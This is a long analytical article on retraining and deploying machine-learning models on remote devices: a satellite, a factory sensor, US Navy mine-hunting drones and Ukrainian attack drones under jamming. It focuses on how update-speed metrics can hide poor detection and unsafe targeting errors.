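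This fallback responds only when a program stops with an error, so a new model that runs without errors but labels every cloud as a lake will stay in place. To catch such a model, the satellite could start with a shadow deployment of a few days, running the old and new models together and sending down the cases where they disagree. Running both doubles the computing, which a small satellite may not be able to sustain for long.

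Wen and colleagues also tried SateLight on a working satellite, BUPT-2. They had time for one test, an update to an encryption program, and the operators confirmed that it succeeded. SateLight's crash recovery has been tested only in the laboratory.

### A factory machine that sends alerts and averages

Factories have the same problem in a milder form. A plant may have hundreds of sensors on a shared or unreliable connection, and detecting that a machine is about to break can't wait for the network to recover. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (Boadu, Kyei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built with AWS IoT Greengrass, Amazon's software for running programs on local devices and managing them from the cloud. A model on the local device uses readings from 14 sensors to predict whether the machine is close to failure. If so, the device sends an alert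 immediately. Otherwise, it sends the average of every ten readings.

They compared this with sending every reading to the cloud. Over 200 readings, traffic fell from 63.6 to 7.2 kilobytes, a drop of about 89% (they state 86.8%). On separate test data, the model caught 91% of readings from machines close to failure, and 78% of its alarms were correct. The "factory" was a rented cloud computer and the sensor data were synthetic, so these figures do not show how the system would perform on a real machine.

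The design hides faults that the model misses, because it averages them with normal readings. The test program simulated a fault by raising every sensor's expected value by 15%. If the model misses one such reading and averages it with nine normal ones, the average rises by only 1.5%.

The reported totals suggest that this happened throughout the traffic test. The device sent 20 summaries averaging 370 bytes, which comes to 7.2 kilobytes and leaves no room for an alert. At ten readings each, the summaries also account for all 200 readings. Each reading had a 10% chance of being a simulated fault, so there should have been about 20 faults, and if the totals are right, the model missed them all. This is probably because some sensor readings in the training data fell as the machines wore out, whereas the simulated faults made all of them rise. Boadu and colleagues do not mention the missed faults,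 and someone who saw only the summaries would have had little reason to suspect them.

The researchers did not test how the system handles a lost connection. Greengrass includes a component that stores outgoing messages during an outage and sends them in order afterwards, and the researchers expect the model to keep working locally in the meantime. They specified a test but left it for future work. They would block the connection for five minutes, check that decisions continued, and measure how long the stored messages took to clear. A longer outage would test storage and recovery much harder, because at five readings a second, five minutes of summaries come to about 56 kilobytes, while a full day's come to 16 megabytes.

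Boadu and colleagues also describe the "Closed-Loop Gap", a term from earlier work by Mateo-Casalí and colleagues. Organisations deploy models but rarely monitor them for drift, and when they retrain, they usually do it by hand. The new system has a channel for sending updated models to the device, but the researchers did not use it for retraining, so their design does not close the gap. A first step would be for the device to send a random sample of complete readings along with its summaries. With one reading in every 20, traffic would still be about 84% lower than if the device sent every reading, and a technician could compare the sampled readings with the state of the machine.

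## The US Navy's mine-hunting drones

Naval mines are explosives left in the water or on the seabed to sink enemy ships. The US Navy searches for them with underwater drones, including the torpedo-shaped MK 18 Mod 2. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to 'Operate at the Wet Edge'* reports that the Navy has received more than 90 of these. An onboard model, known as automatic target recognition, marks possible mines in the vehicle's sonar images.

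Radio barely travels through seawater, so a submerged drone can't send its records or receive a new model. An opponent can also change the kinds of mines it lays. In 2022 the Navy started Project AMMO to update the drones' models faster. Published figures show that updates did get faster, but not whether the new models find more mines.

### Why a detector fails on a new seabed

The drones rely mainly on side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound to the left and right and builds a picture from the echoes, line by line, as the drone moves forward. An object on the seabed reflects sound strongly and keeps it from reaching the ground behind, so it shows up as a bright patch with a dark shadow. Little else looks like that on flat sand, but rocks, sand ripples and lost fishing gear also make bright patches and shadows, and rough ground can hide a mine's shadow altogether.

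*Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes further difficulties. Marine growth and currents change how an object looks, and the way sound travels through the water can change the object's apparent size. The sonar image also depends on the direction of approach, so a full survey takes two passes at right angles. Guerneve works for SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that develops detectors for the Navy.

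Navy SBIR's 2023 request for proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, states that existing detectors were made for uniform seabeds with little marine life and could not tell targets from clutter elsewhere. When a bidder asked about future sensors, officials replied that they did not expect a detector to work on datasets it had not been trained on.

An opponent adds to the problem by laying a type of mine missing from the training data, placing familiar mines among rocks, or scattering harmless objects that look like mines. A minelayer gets much slower feedback than a malware writer, but may still learn something by seeing which mines the Navy removes.

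### From a call for tools to a $99.7 million contract

According to Verdict, the Navy was concerned in 2022 that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. It turned to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. The DIU asked for proposals that spring, received 30, and reached agreements with five companies in the autumn.

The five companies did not build the detectors. ExecutiveBiz names Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory among the developers who did. The five supplied the tools around the models:

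- Domino Data Lab provided the shared platform on which the teams trained and released models, and which joined the other tools together.
- Weights & Biases kept track of the versions of the data and the models, so that developers could trace how they had made each one.
- Arize AI monitored data and models. Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* page adds that its software grouped similar data to help developers identify new targets.
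- Fiddler AI raised alerts when sensor data differed from the training data, and helped developers see why a model had made a particular decision.
- Latent AI supplied what Fiddler AI calls a "Tactical Edge Optimization platform", which suggests software for fitting models to the drones' small computers.

The main trial came in autumn 2023, during a naval exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. Commander Eli Ford of the Navy's expeditionary missions office told the DIU that crews collected sensor data, developers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and the updated models went back to the operators. The DIU reported that the tools had cut update time by 97%. In June 2024 it announced that all five companies would move into production. Bloomberg reported a ceiling of $7.5 million on their contracts.

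Domino later received larger sums. In April 2025, Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported that the deal would let Domino and its partners continue their work, and that the work was expanding beyond mines. In April 2026, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, linked the award to the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil tanker route where President Trump had said the Navy was clearing Iranian mines.

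Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". This was a hypothetical example from the supplier, and the Navy did not immediately comment. Stone does not report any case of a drone with an updated model finding a mine in the strait. A week would be enough only if the developers already had sonar images of Iranian mines or could get them quickly.

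### One drone's trip through the cycle

The drone crosses a search area in parallel lines and records sonar and camera images while its detector marks possible mines. The crew recovers the records when the drone surfaces or comes back aboard. Getting them to the developers may take longer. Stuart Wagner, then the Navy department's chief data and AI officer, described the general problem in Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025). He said that links from warships are so limited that flying a hard drive to the United States is often faster than transmitting its contents, and that combat aircraft often record over the last flight's data before anyone copies it.

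Developers then look for the detector's failures. They can't study every image, so a neural network turns each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. A program called UMAP plots these lists as points on a flat map. A cluster far from the training data may show a new kind of seabed or mine, and a person opens a few of the images to find out. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* illustrates the process with sunken planes that a sonar model had mistaken for ships. The method works less well for a mine that the detector missed on ordinary sand, because that image is plotted among thousands of familiar ones and nobody has a reason to open it.

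An analyst can label an object as a probable mine, but confirming it usually takes a diver or a vehicle with a camera. People rarely inspect places where neither the detector nor the analyst saw anything, so inspections can measure the detector's precision but not its recall, the share of mines it finds. To estimate recall, the Navy has to search some areas thoroughly by another method or place dummy mines at known positions.

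The developers retrain the model on the new labels together with older data. They may end up with many models. Captain Jon Haase, who managed the drone programme, told GovCIO Media & Research that the Navy would need "a fleet of models" and a register of which to use in each environment. One detector then doesn't have to work on every seabed, but a crew can load the wrong model.

### Compiling the model for the drone

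The drone's computer is much smaller than the servers that trained the model, and it may have a different kind of processor. Compilation translates the model from a general description of its calculations into instructions for one particular processor. The compiler merges steps where it can, so that the processor fetches each number from memory once instead of several times. It often also stores the weights less precisely, which engineers call quantisation. Training commonly uses 32 bits for each weight, and a compiled model may use 8:

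q = round(w / s), after which the drone uses s × q in place of w

Here w is the original weight, q is a whole number from −127 to 127, and s is the step size. If the largest weight in a layer is 2.54, then s = 2.54 / 127 = 0.02. A weight of 0.313 gives q = 16, so the drone uses 16 × 0.02 = 0.32. A model with 10 million weights shrinks from 40 megabytes to 10 and is quicker to send.

No weight in this layer changes by more than 0.01, but the errors can add up from layer to layer. A mine that scored 0.51 before compilation may score 0.49 afterwards, and if the alarm threshold is 0.50, the software will no longer report it. Developers therefore need to test the compiled model on each type of hardware in the fleet. The Navy's 2023 request required software for Nvidia processors, and officials named a newer one, the Orin, as a candidate for the next generation of drones.

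Once the compiled model passes its tests, the Navy sends it to the drone. Bloomberg reports that the drone can receive it by remote link while floating on the surface, and that crews previously had to take the drone out of the water. File size matters here, as it does for a satellite.

### How much faster the updates became

Officials and suppliers have given several versions of the improvement.

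| Who gave the figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DIU, June 2024 | Six months to update | A few days |
| Major Nick Ksiazek of the DIU, 2024 | Six months to deploy | Less than one week |
| Domino, June 2024 | 12 months to retrain, six months to deploy | Two weeks for each |
| Domino, August 2026 | 12 months to retrain, six months to deploy | Six days for each |

The two DIU figures are consistent with each other and with the 97% cut, since 3% of six months is between five and six days. Domino Data Lab (2024), published on the same day as the DIU's announcement, gives a figure of two weeks, which is a cut of only about 92% from six months. Neither organization explains the difference, but the DIU's percentage came from one exercise in which everyone was ready for the data to arrive, and Domino may have been describing more routine work.

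Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) gives the later figures of six days for retraining and six for deployment. These add up to twelve days if deployment follows retraining, but the company also writes of a "6 day cycle", as if the two happened together. It is also unclear when the measured time begins. If recovering and labelling the data takes three weeks and the published figures exclude it, a six-day cycle would cut the full update time from about 201 days to 27, or by 87%.

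Even on the least favourable reading, the Navy made a large improvement, and part of it probably involved no loss of quality. Domino reports that software updates used to follow the hardware maintenance schedule, so a finished model could sit unused until its drone was due for maintenance. Ending that wait saves time without shortening testing.

### Less work for sailors

Bloomberg also reported, citing Alex Campbell, who led the DIU's work with the Navy, that the time needed to search the seabed for mines had halved and that missions were two days shorter and used ten fewer sailors. These gains seem to come from having a detector on the drone at all, which replaced much of the work of looking through images by hand. The figures do not compare a drone whose model is a week old with one whose model is six months old. Bloomberg does not say how many missions the figures cover or how the gains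 were measured.

Review time can also fall because a detector has become worse. Suppose a search area contains 20 mines and hundreds of mine-sized rocks.

| | Mines flagged | Rocks flagged | Images to review | Mines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 18 | 400 | 418 | 2 |
| New model | 14 | 100 | 114 | 6 |

The new model cuts the sailors' work by almost three-quarters but misses three times as many mines, so reporting only the hours saved would make it look like a success.

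### Missing evidence on detection

Inaccurate models and slow updates led to AMMO, but officials and suppliers have published numbers only for the speed of updates. Neither their announcements nor the press reports about them give a detection rate, a false-positive rate or an independent test from before and after an update. Domino and Fiddler both mention better accuracy without giving a figure. Weights & Biases quotes Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded the task force involved, as saying that his force could update its models while "remaining confident in their performance". The company also says its own software passed three phases of government testing, but these covered functions, security and automated deployment, and didn't measure how well any detector finds mines.

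The Navy may have good results that it keeps secret, since a published detection rate would help an opponent choose which mines to lay. It has the means to measure that rate, as its 2023 request included a plan to check new detectors against government data with known targets. Detection at sea also seems to have remained difficult. *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), a separate call by UxSAI for maritime detection software, begins by stating that computer vision "rarely performs as intended".

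Academic benchmarks can't fill the gap. *Why Domain Matters* (2026) points out that two public datasets meant to test underwater detectors across different environments simulate them by altering the style of the images. A detector that scores well on these datasets may not do as well when the real seabed changes.

### How a quick update can make a detector worse

An earlier SeeByte experiment shows why the missing figures matter. De Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system*, simulated sonar images of 160 environments with different seabeds and noise levels. They trained a detector on 49 of the simpler environments, then sent it on simulated missions to look for cones, cylinders and wedges. After every ten images, they retrained it with correct labels, which stood in for the labels a human operator would provide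 during the mission.

They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The table shows how the score varied with the training images.

| Images used for retraining | Mission over one environment (81.3 at the start) | Mission over several (80.5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The last ten from the mission | +2.2 | −4.0 |
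| The last ten, plus random older images | +5.3 | +3.6 |
| Mission images and older images that resemble the current seabed | +6.1 | +5.3 |

When the seabed kept changing, retraining the detector on only the latest images made it perform worse than not retraining it at all, because it adapted to ground that the drone was leaving behind. Retraining it just as often but with older images included made it perform better than no retraining. The sonar was simulated and the objects had simple shapes, so the sizes of these effects may not hold at sea. The detector also received perfect labels, which a real crew under time pressure could not provide.

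A test before release should catch such a failure, but in a week the Navy can find few real mines to test on. Suppose it has images of 40 mines from a new area, of which the old model finds 32 and the new one 35. The new model finds 5 that the old one misses, and misses 2 that the old one finds. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 would happen by chance about 45% of the time, so the developers would have little evidence that the new model was better.

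Guerneve and colleagues' program creates more test cases from sonar images. It estimates the shape of the seabed from an image, places a digital model of an object on it, and calculates how the object would have appeared on sonar. A neural network then makes the result look more realistic. Because the program placed the objects itself, it can count how many the detector finds and how many false alarms it raises. Repeating this at many positions produces a map of where detection is poor, and the drone can return to those places at the end of its mission. Each image takes between half a second and a minute, which is fast enough to do on board.

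The Navy could use the same technique to compare two versions of a detector by running both on the same thousands of test images. This would show whether an update had worsened detection on older seabeds, but not how either version handled a mine whose shape the engineers did not have on file. The published demonstration of the drone's return trip used a simulated mission.

### The 2026 strategy and mean time to effect

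The Navy has since made speed the main measure of its work with data and AI. Wagner explained why in August 2025. In Ukraine, he said, one side could answer the other's new tactic within 24 hours, and the US could not rebuild its fleet before a possible war over Taiwan in 2027, so it should improve the equipment it had. He blamed slow progress on data that never left the ships, contradictory secrecy rules that people had to apply by hand, and software security approvals that could take months. He expected a final draft of the strategy to be signed within about a month. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced the signing on July 14, eleven months after he spoke.

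The seven-page strategy describes a loop called the Bits2Effects Cycle, with five stages:

1. Collect data from sensors, weapons and vehicles.
2. Move the data to where people can process it.
3. Decide how secret it is and who may use it.
4. Analyse it and develop a response, such as a retrained model.
5. Test the response, put it into use, and collect data on the result.

MeriTalk explains that each stage depends on the one before, so the Navy can use the cycle to find out where work gets stuck. The main measure is mean time to effect. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes it as the time from the capture of new data to a concrete military response. Averaged over n cases, that is:

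mean time to effect = (1/n) × Σ (time of response − time of data capture)

This measures speed better than most of the AMMO figures because, like the update time, it covers every step, including the weeks that data may spend on a hard drive. It also gives commanders a reason to fix dull problems, such as secrecy labels, that detector suppliers cannot solve.

The mean time to effect leaves out cases that never produce a response. Suppose the drones record ten new types of mine, and the Navy updates its models for five of them in six days each but never notices the other five. The mean is six days. If the Navy later finds one of the missed types and takes 186 days to respond, the mean rises to 36 days, although the fleet is now safer. The mean also leaves out data that a crew records over before anyone reads it.

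A mean update time can also hide slow, difficult updates among easy ones. If a team makes four difficult updates that take 30 days each, the mean is 30 days. If it also makes 36 trivial updates that take a day each, the mean falls to 3.9 days, even though the difficult updates still take 30.

Most importantly, the mean time to effect does not measure whether the response worked. A retrained model that misses more mines scores the same as one that misses fewer, if both take equally long. Testing is part of the fifth stage, so each day of it worsens the score. The U.S. Naval Institute describes a similar measure in computer security, the mean time to patch, as a measure of an organisation's agility that takes no account of the particular threat. Domino's August 2026 article presents AMMO as a model of how to lower the mean time to effect but gives no detection rate.

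Other parts of the strategy add to the pressure for speed. It moves decisions about risk to the lowest level possible. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy to 'out-learn and out-fight'* reports that a new AI War Council will approve in advance wartime changes to the rules for deploying AI. The strategy also holds that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. But Navy officials intend to look at more than speed. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, listed cost and operational effectiveness among the criteria the service uses to judge its investments. Teams are due to start reporting on their cycles between October and December 2026, and the contents of those reports will show how much weight the Navy gives to effectiveness.

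There is a strong case for accepting an imperfect update when the current model is nearly useless. If a detector finds 20% of a new type of mine and a hasty update would find 60%, waiting months for a version that finds 70% would leave ships in danger for little benefit. If the current model already finds 90%, a hasty update can improve detection only slightly and could make it much worse. The Navy can tell these situations apart only by measuring the detection rate, so a policy of moving fast depends on a figure that the mean time to effect doesn't include.

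Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, also want the military to learn faster than its enemies, but in their version of the loop only "validated changes" go back to the force. The Navy could adopt that condition when it measures how long an update takes, by counting the update as finished only when the new model has beaten the old one on the same labelled images, including images of older seabeds and mines. When there is no time for a full test, a drone with enough computing power could run both models, and sailors could review anything that either one flags. They would have more false alarms to check, but any mine that the old model detects would still be flagged, even if the new model misses it.

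## Ukraine's drones under jamming

The US Navy's drones lose contact with their maintainers because seawater blocks radio. In Ukraine, Russian forces deliberately jam the connection, and they adapt to drone software by disguising the vehicles and positions it has to recognise.

The most common attack drone on this front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four propellers and an explosive charge. A pilot wearing video goggles steers it into its target by radio. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews, puts Ukraine's 2024 output at more than 1.5 million FPVs.

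### Why guidance moved onto the drone

Jammers broadcast strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, drowning out the pilot's commands and the drone's video. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives a rare count of how often jamming succeeds. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with an FPV team in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's flights. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning brought down about 3% more, and interference from other drones brought down at least another 3%.

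The pilot's link to the drone tends to fail near the target, where the pilot needs it most. Troops place small jammers beside valuable equipment, and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 30 km/h travels about 20 metres.

On-board guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks on, typically from about a kilometre away. One program then tracks the target from frame to frame while another controls the flight. The pilot can make small corrections while the link works, and the drone continues without it if it fails. Some drones also carry a recognition model that proposes targets for the pilot to confirm. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module, with its own camera and small computer, for $50 to $100.

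In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such software, out of nearly 2 million drones in total. Trench Art reports that the software spread widely among FPVs in 2025 and among longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, describes those longer-range drones as much more resistant to jamming. Some crews instead use fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and keeps the video coming back. But Jajcay notes that a drone with ten kilometres of cable costs about twice as much as a radio model and can lose control if the cable snags.

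On-board guidance keeps the drone flying when the link fails, but the maintainers stop receiving video, so they cannot see whether the software held the target, drifted onto a nearby bush or hit anything. Any recording on board an FPV is destroyed when the drone explodes, whereas a satellite can store its records until the next contact. The best remaining evidence is video from a second drone that was watching.

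Delivering an update is much easier because the crew has the drone with them before launch. Jajcay mentions that crews could sometimes fix a faulty drone in the field with new software.

### From footage to a new model

A group of volunteers began building Ukraine's main system for analysing military footage in 2022, and later became the Avengers team at the Ministry of Defence. Their first models watched Russian columns through fixed cameras beside major roads. Then Russian forces withdrew from the north, the fighting settled along a front line, and the columns mostly disappeared. The models lost much of their value, a clear case of data drift, and the team had to start again with drone footage. According to CSIS, the process now works roughly like this:

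1. Drones send video to DELTA, the armed forces' shared system for maps and data.
2. Volunteers and private companies help label the vehicles and other objects in it. They follow common rules, which cover such things as image resolution and season.
3. The Avengers team keeps a separate validation set for measuring performance. For one type of tank, it includes different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets.
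4. Developers select footage that resembles what their own drone will see, for example from the same type of camera at the same height, and train a small model on it.
5. They fit the model to the drone's computer and retrain it as new footage arrives.

Small models run on cheap chips and take less time to retrain. CSIS also reports that they analyse drone footage much more accurately than one large general model.

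The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports a dataset of 5 million labelled frames. The number of separate flights matters more than the number of frames, as with tiles cut from one satellite image, and the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* puts the number of flights in the tens of thousands.

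The ministry also states that a system trained on these frames detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. It does not explain how it counted "all" targets or give a false-positive rate. The count may leave out targets that nobody found, as with the Navy's mines. The ministry's later announcement, *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, reports more than 75,000 streams a day in DELTA as a whole. If both figures count streams in the same way, the detector was processing about 4% of DELTA's streams.

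### Who may train on the data

A government resolution of March 2026 lets approved companies train models on the dataset through a platform called Avengers Labs. Applicants must not be under sanctions, have owners or managers with ties to Russia, or do business there or in occupied territory. Britain became the first foreign partner in August, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). A month later, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that up to 12 British defence companies could take part.

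The companies train their models inside the ministry's protected system, and the data do not leave it. This limits what a spy could steal from a supplier. The ministry could also use the system to test every model on the same validation set before release, though none of these announcements mentions such a requirement.

The ministry runs a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, on software from the American company Palantir. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes the platform's first collection, which contains ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets for drones that intercept other drones. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use the platform, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Developers can also train models outside both platforms, on their own recordings or on videos from social media. A central test would not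 automatically cover those models.

### Hit rates with and without on-board guidance

People CSIS interviewed at several military organisations and companies agreed that on-board guidance raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are estimates, not based on a count of flights. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but the midpoints of the two ranges give a fivefold increase. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so the benefit depends heavily on the pilot's skill.

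Without on-board guidance, Jajcay's team hit the intended target on 43% of its flights. His figures allow a rough check on the larger claim. On about 10% of flights, the drone reached the target but the warhead failed, which means warheads failed on nearly one in five of the drones that arrived. If guidance had brought every jammed drone to its target, and their warheads had failed at that same rate, the hit rate would have been about 68%. To reach 70–80%, the software would also have had to prevent other failures, such as pilots' mistakes. That is plausible, but only if the software made few mistakes itself.

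The HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing, has more published results than most. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a reprint of a Politico article, gives figures from the front. Militarnyi's *WELT* traces those figures to a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. UNITED24 Media and razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* cover tests on training grounds. draftidf.co.il's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* repeats a claim soldiers make in a Ukrainian state media film.

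| Source | Hits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ECCI | 5 of 14 | Front-line missions in Ukraine |
| UNITED24 Media | 17 of 17 | German training ground, October 2025 |
| razomua.media | 15 of 17 | Exercise in Lithuania with jamming, spring 2026 |
| draftidf.co.il | About 80% of launches | Front line, number of launches not given |

Helsing reasonably objected that 14 missions are too few to judge by. The 95% confidence interval for 5 successes in 14 missions is about 13% to 65%, but even the top of that range is far below the results from the training grounds. Most of the failures came from technical faults such as unstable video rather than Russian countermeasures.

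The 14 missions also may not have tested AI guidance at all. According to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, described by Kyiv Post, the Helsing drones meant for Ukraine lacked the AI components for guidance and target recognition. The same presentation reported that only 25% of HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment. At that launch rate, if 80% of the launched drones hit their targets, a crew would score hits with only 20% of its drones.

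On-board guidance probably helps a great deal against jamming, because the drone doesn't need a link when the link is most likely to fail. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because none of these sources compares the same drones and crews over the same weeks with guidance on and off.

### How long an advantage lasts

CSIS reports, based on interviews rather than a count of cases, that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy encrypted software. Russian troops can still defeat a recognition model without copying or seeing its code, if they notice which disguises work against it.

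Better figures exist for weapons without a recognition model. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) cites data on GMLRS guided rockets from RUSI, a British defence institute. Their hit rate fell from 70% in 2022 to 30% in 2023 and 2024, and to about 8% in 2025, as Russian forces adapted. The article does not give the number of launches these figures cover or indicate whether the targets became harder to hit.

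A drone can also regain a lost advantage. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes the FP-1, a long-range drone that apparently surprised Russian air defences in late 2024. Its success rate then fell steeply for a long time, but by 2026 its maker saw signs of a recovery.

These cases suggest that a weapon becomes less effective over months or years, while a single tactic may work for only days. Wagner, the US Navy official, spoke of a reply within 24 hours but gave no data. No comparable figure has appeared for how long a recognition model on a Ukrainian drone stays accurate.

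There is equally little published evidence on how often the software changes. CSIS reports that engineers retrain recognition models often, but does not say how many versions they release. It gives an update time only for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings. The full update takes longer, because the team must then retrain the model and upgrade the stations remotely. Collecting data is also easier for Zvook than for an FPV drone, because Zvook's stations survive the encounter and can send back their recordings.

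Fitting one company's recognition kit to a new model of drone takes even longer, from several weeks to a month. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew that reports faults to Helsing through a support chat. An earlier Helsing drone did badly at first, but the unit's senior sergeant told DW that it hit more than 50% of its targets in that area after the company improved it. This is some evidence that feedback led to a better product, but DW does not give the number of flights, the earlier hit rate or the time the changes took.

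### How missing records flatter a poor model

Suppose a unit flies 100 missions with an old version of its guidance software and 100 with a new one. The new version relies more on the pilot's small corrections, so it does slightly better when the link to the pilot works and much worse when it fails. The link fails on 40 flights in each group, and the developers receive records only from the other 60 in each group.

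| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hits with a working link (recorded) | 42 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Hits after the link failed (not recorded) | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hit rate in the records | 70% | 75% |
| True hit rate | 62% | 49% |

The new version has lowered the hit rate by 13 points and almost stopped working on jammed flights, which the developers built the software to handle. But the developers see an improvement of five points and release it everywhere.

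If they had counted launches, they would have known that flights were missing from the records. The new version's hit rate is 45% if all 40 missing flights failed and 85% if they all hit. The old version's range is 42% to 82%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the records cannot show which version is better.

To find out, the unit could choose half of the flights at random before launch and have a reconnaissance drone follow them. The drone would observe about 20 jammed flights for each version, with about 10 hits for the old version and 2 for the new one. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The choice has to be random, as with a satellite's images, because otherwise the drone could miss the jammed flights.

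Missing footage distorts training as well as testing. Jammers often protect the most valuable equipment, so returned video may mostly show less protected vehicles. A model trained on that video learns from fewer examples of the most important targets.

### Uneven reports and changing conditions

Crews also have more reason to report successes than failures. The ministry confirms strikes through DELTA, and its ePoints programme rewards the units with the best results. The monthly total of confirmed strikes rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Without the number of attempts, it is unclear whether better drones, more drones or longer days explain the increase. Jajcay points out that few FPVs can see in the dark and that a winter night in Ukraine lasts 14 hours.

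Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov acknowledged that the points data were not enough. In *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*, the ministry announced a system in which every crew records its flights, including the drone type, launch point, route and mission. The ministry's *Mission Control data*, published six months after the system was introduced, counted more than 230,000 reports a week and stated that the system also covers failures and lost equipment. These records could supply the missing denominator. However, the published results cover costs, such as nearly $5 of Russian losses for each dollar spent in June, and not hit rates for different software versions. The announcement also does not list the software version among the details crews enter.

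A hit rate can change a great deal depending on which missions are counted. Jajcay's 43% falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions that his team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, which implies that the team declined between 30% and 53% of requests. If a team accepted harder missions because its software had improved, it could hit more targets even as its hit rate per flight fell.

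Hits also vary in value. Most of the team's flights were against targets that another weapon had already struck. The commander of the HX-2 crew told DW that the drone's software cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed, so a second strike on a wreck could raise the hit rate but achieve little.

Finally, different software versions fly in different conditions. The same crew aborted one flight when clouds made navigation difficult, hit a truck on the next, and credited better weather. If the software had changed between those flights, the update might have gotten the credit instead. A unit can reduce this problem by carrying both versions and choosing one at random before each launch, so both face a similar mix of weather and jamming.

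### Updating in the field or testing first

The argument for updating drone software within days is that Russian forces keep changing their jamming. If a central laboratory releases an update a month after such a change, it may solve a problem that no longer exists. Crews notice the changes first, and their drones are cheap. If an update makes drones miss more often, the unit may lose a few dozen before it goes back to the old version, but this could do less harm than a month with software that no longer works.

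That reasoning does not apply to mistaken targets, because an update that confuses a civilian van with a military truck can kill people. According to CSIS, a person approves each target in Ukrainian practice. This catches many recognition errors before the drone locks on. If the link fails after lock-on, nobody can call the drone off when the software switches to another vehicle or a civilian walks into the area. The ministry also describes a use in which a drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts on it. In that use, a recognition error could lead directly to a strike.

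A few good flights cannot rule out such errors. If a new version chose the wrong target on one flight in ten, ten flights in a row would still go well 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 varied cases without a mistake. No crew can fly that many in a week, but a central team can quickly replay 3,000 stored scenes on a computer once someone has labelled them. The scenes must include civilian vehicles, friendly troops and equipment that is already destroyed. The test covers only recorded situations, so it can miss the newest disguises.

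Field updates also increase the number of software versions in use. The Australian Army Research Centre counts more than 500 Ukrainian companies making drones by 2025, up from seven in 2022, and Jajcay recalls that a single unit often got its drones from many suppliers. Suppose a brigade flies five types of drone, each with four versions of the software, and completes 1,000 missions in a month. That gives 20 combinations with about 50 missions each. At a hit rate of 50%, the margin of error for each combination is about 14 percentage points, so the brigade could easily overlook a version that hits 10 points less often. An update may also be incompatible with some drones, for example if it requires a camera they lack. And a warning about a dangerous fault is of little use to a crew that doesn't know which version it has.

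Drones in storage make this worse because they keep their old software until somebody updates them. Crews may open boxes months later and find a version that front-line units have already abandoned. According to Kyiv Post, the German presentation found that about 40% of the Helsing shipments were still in Ukraine's inventory.

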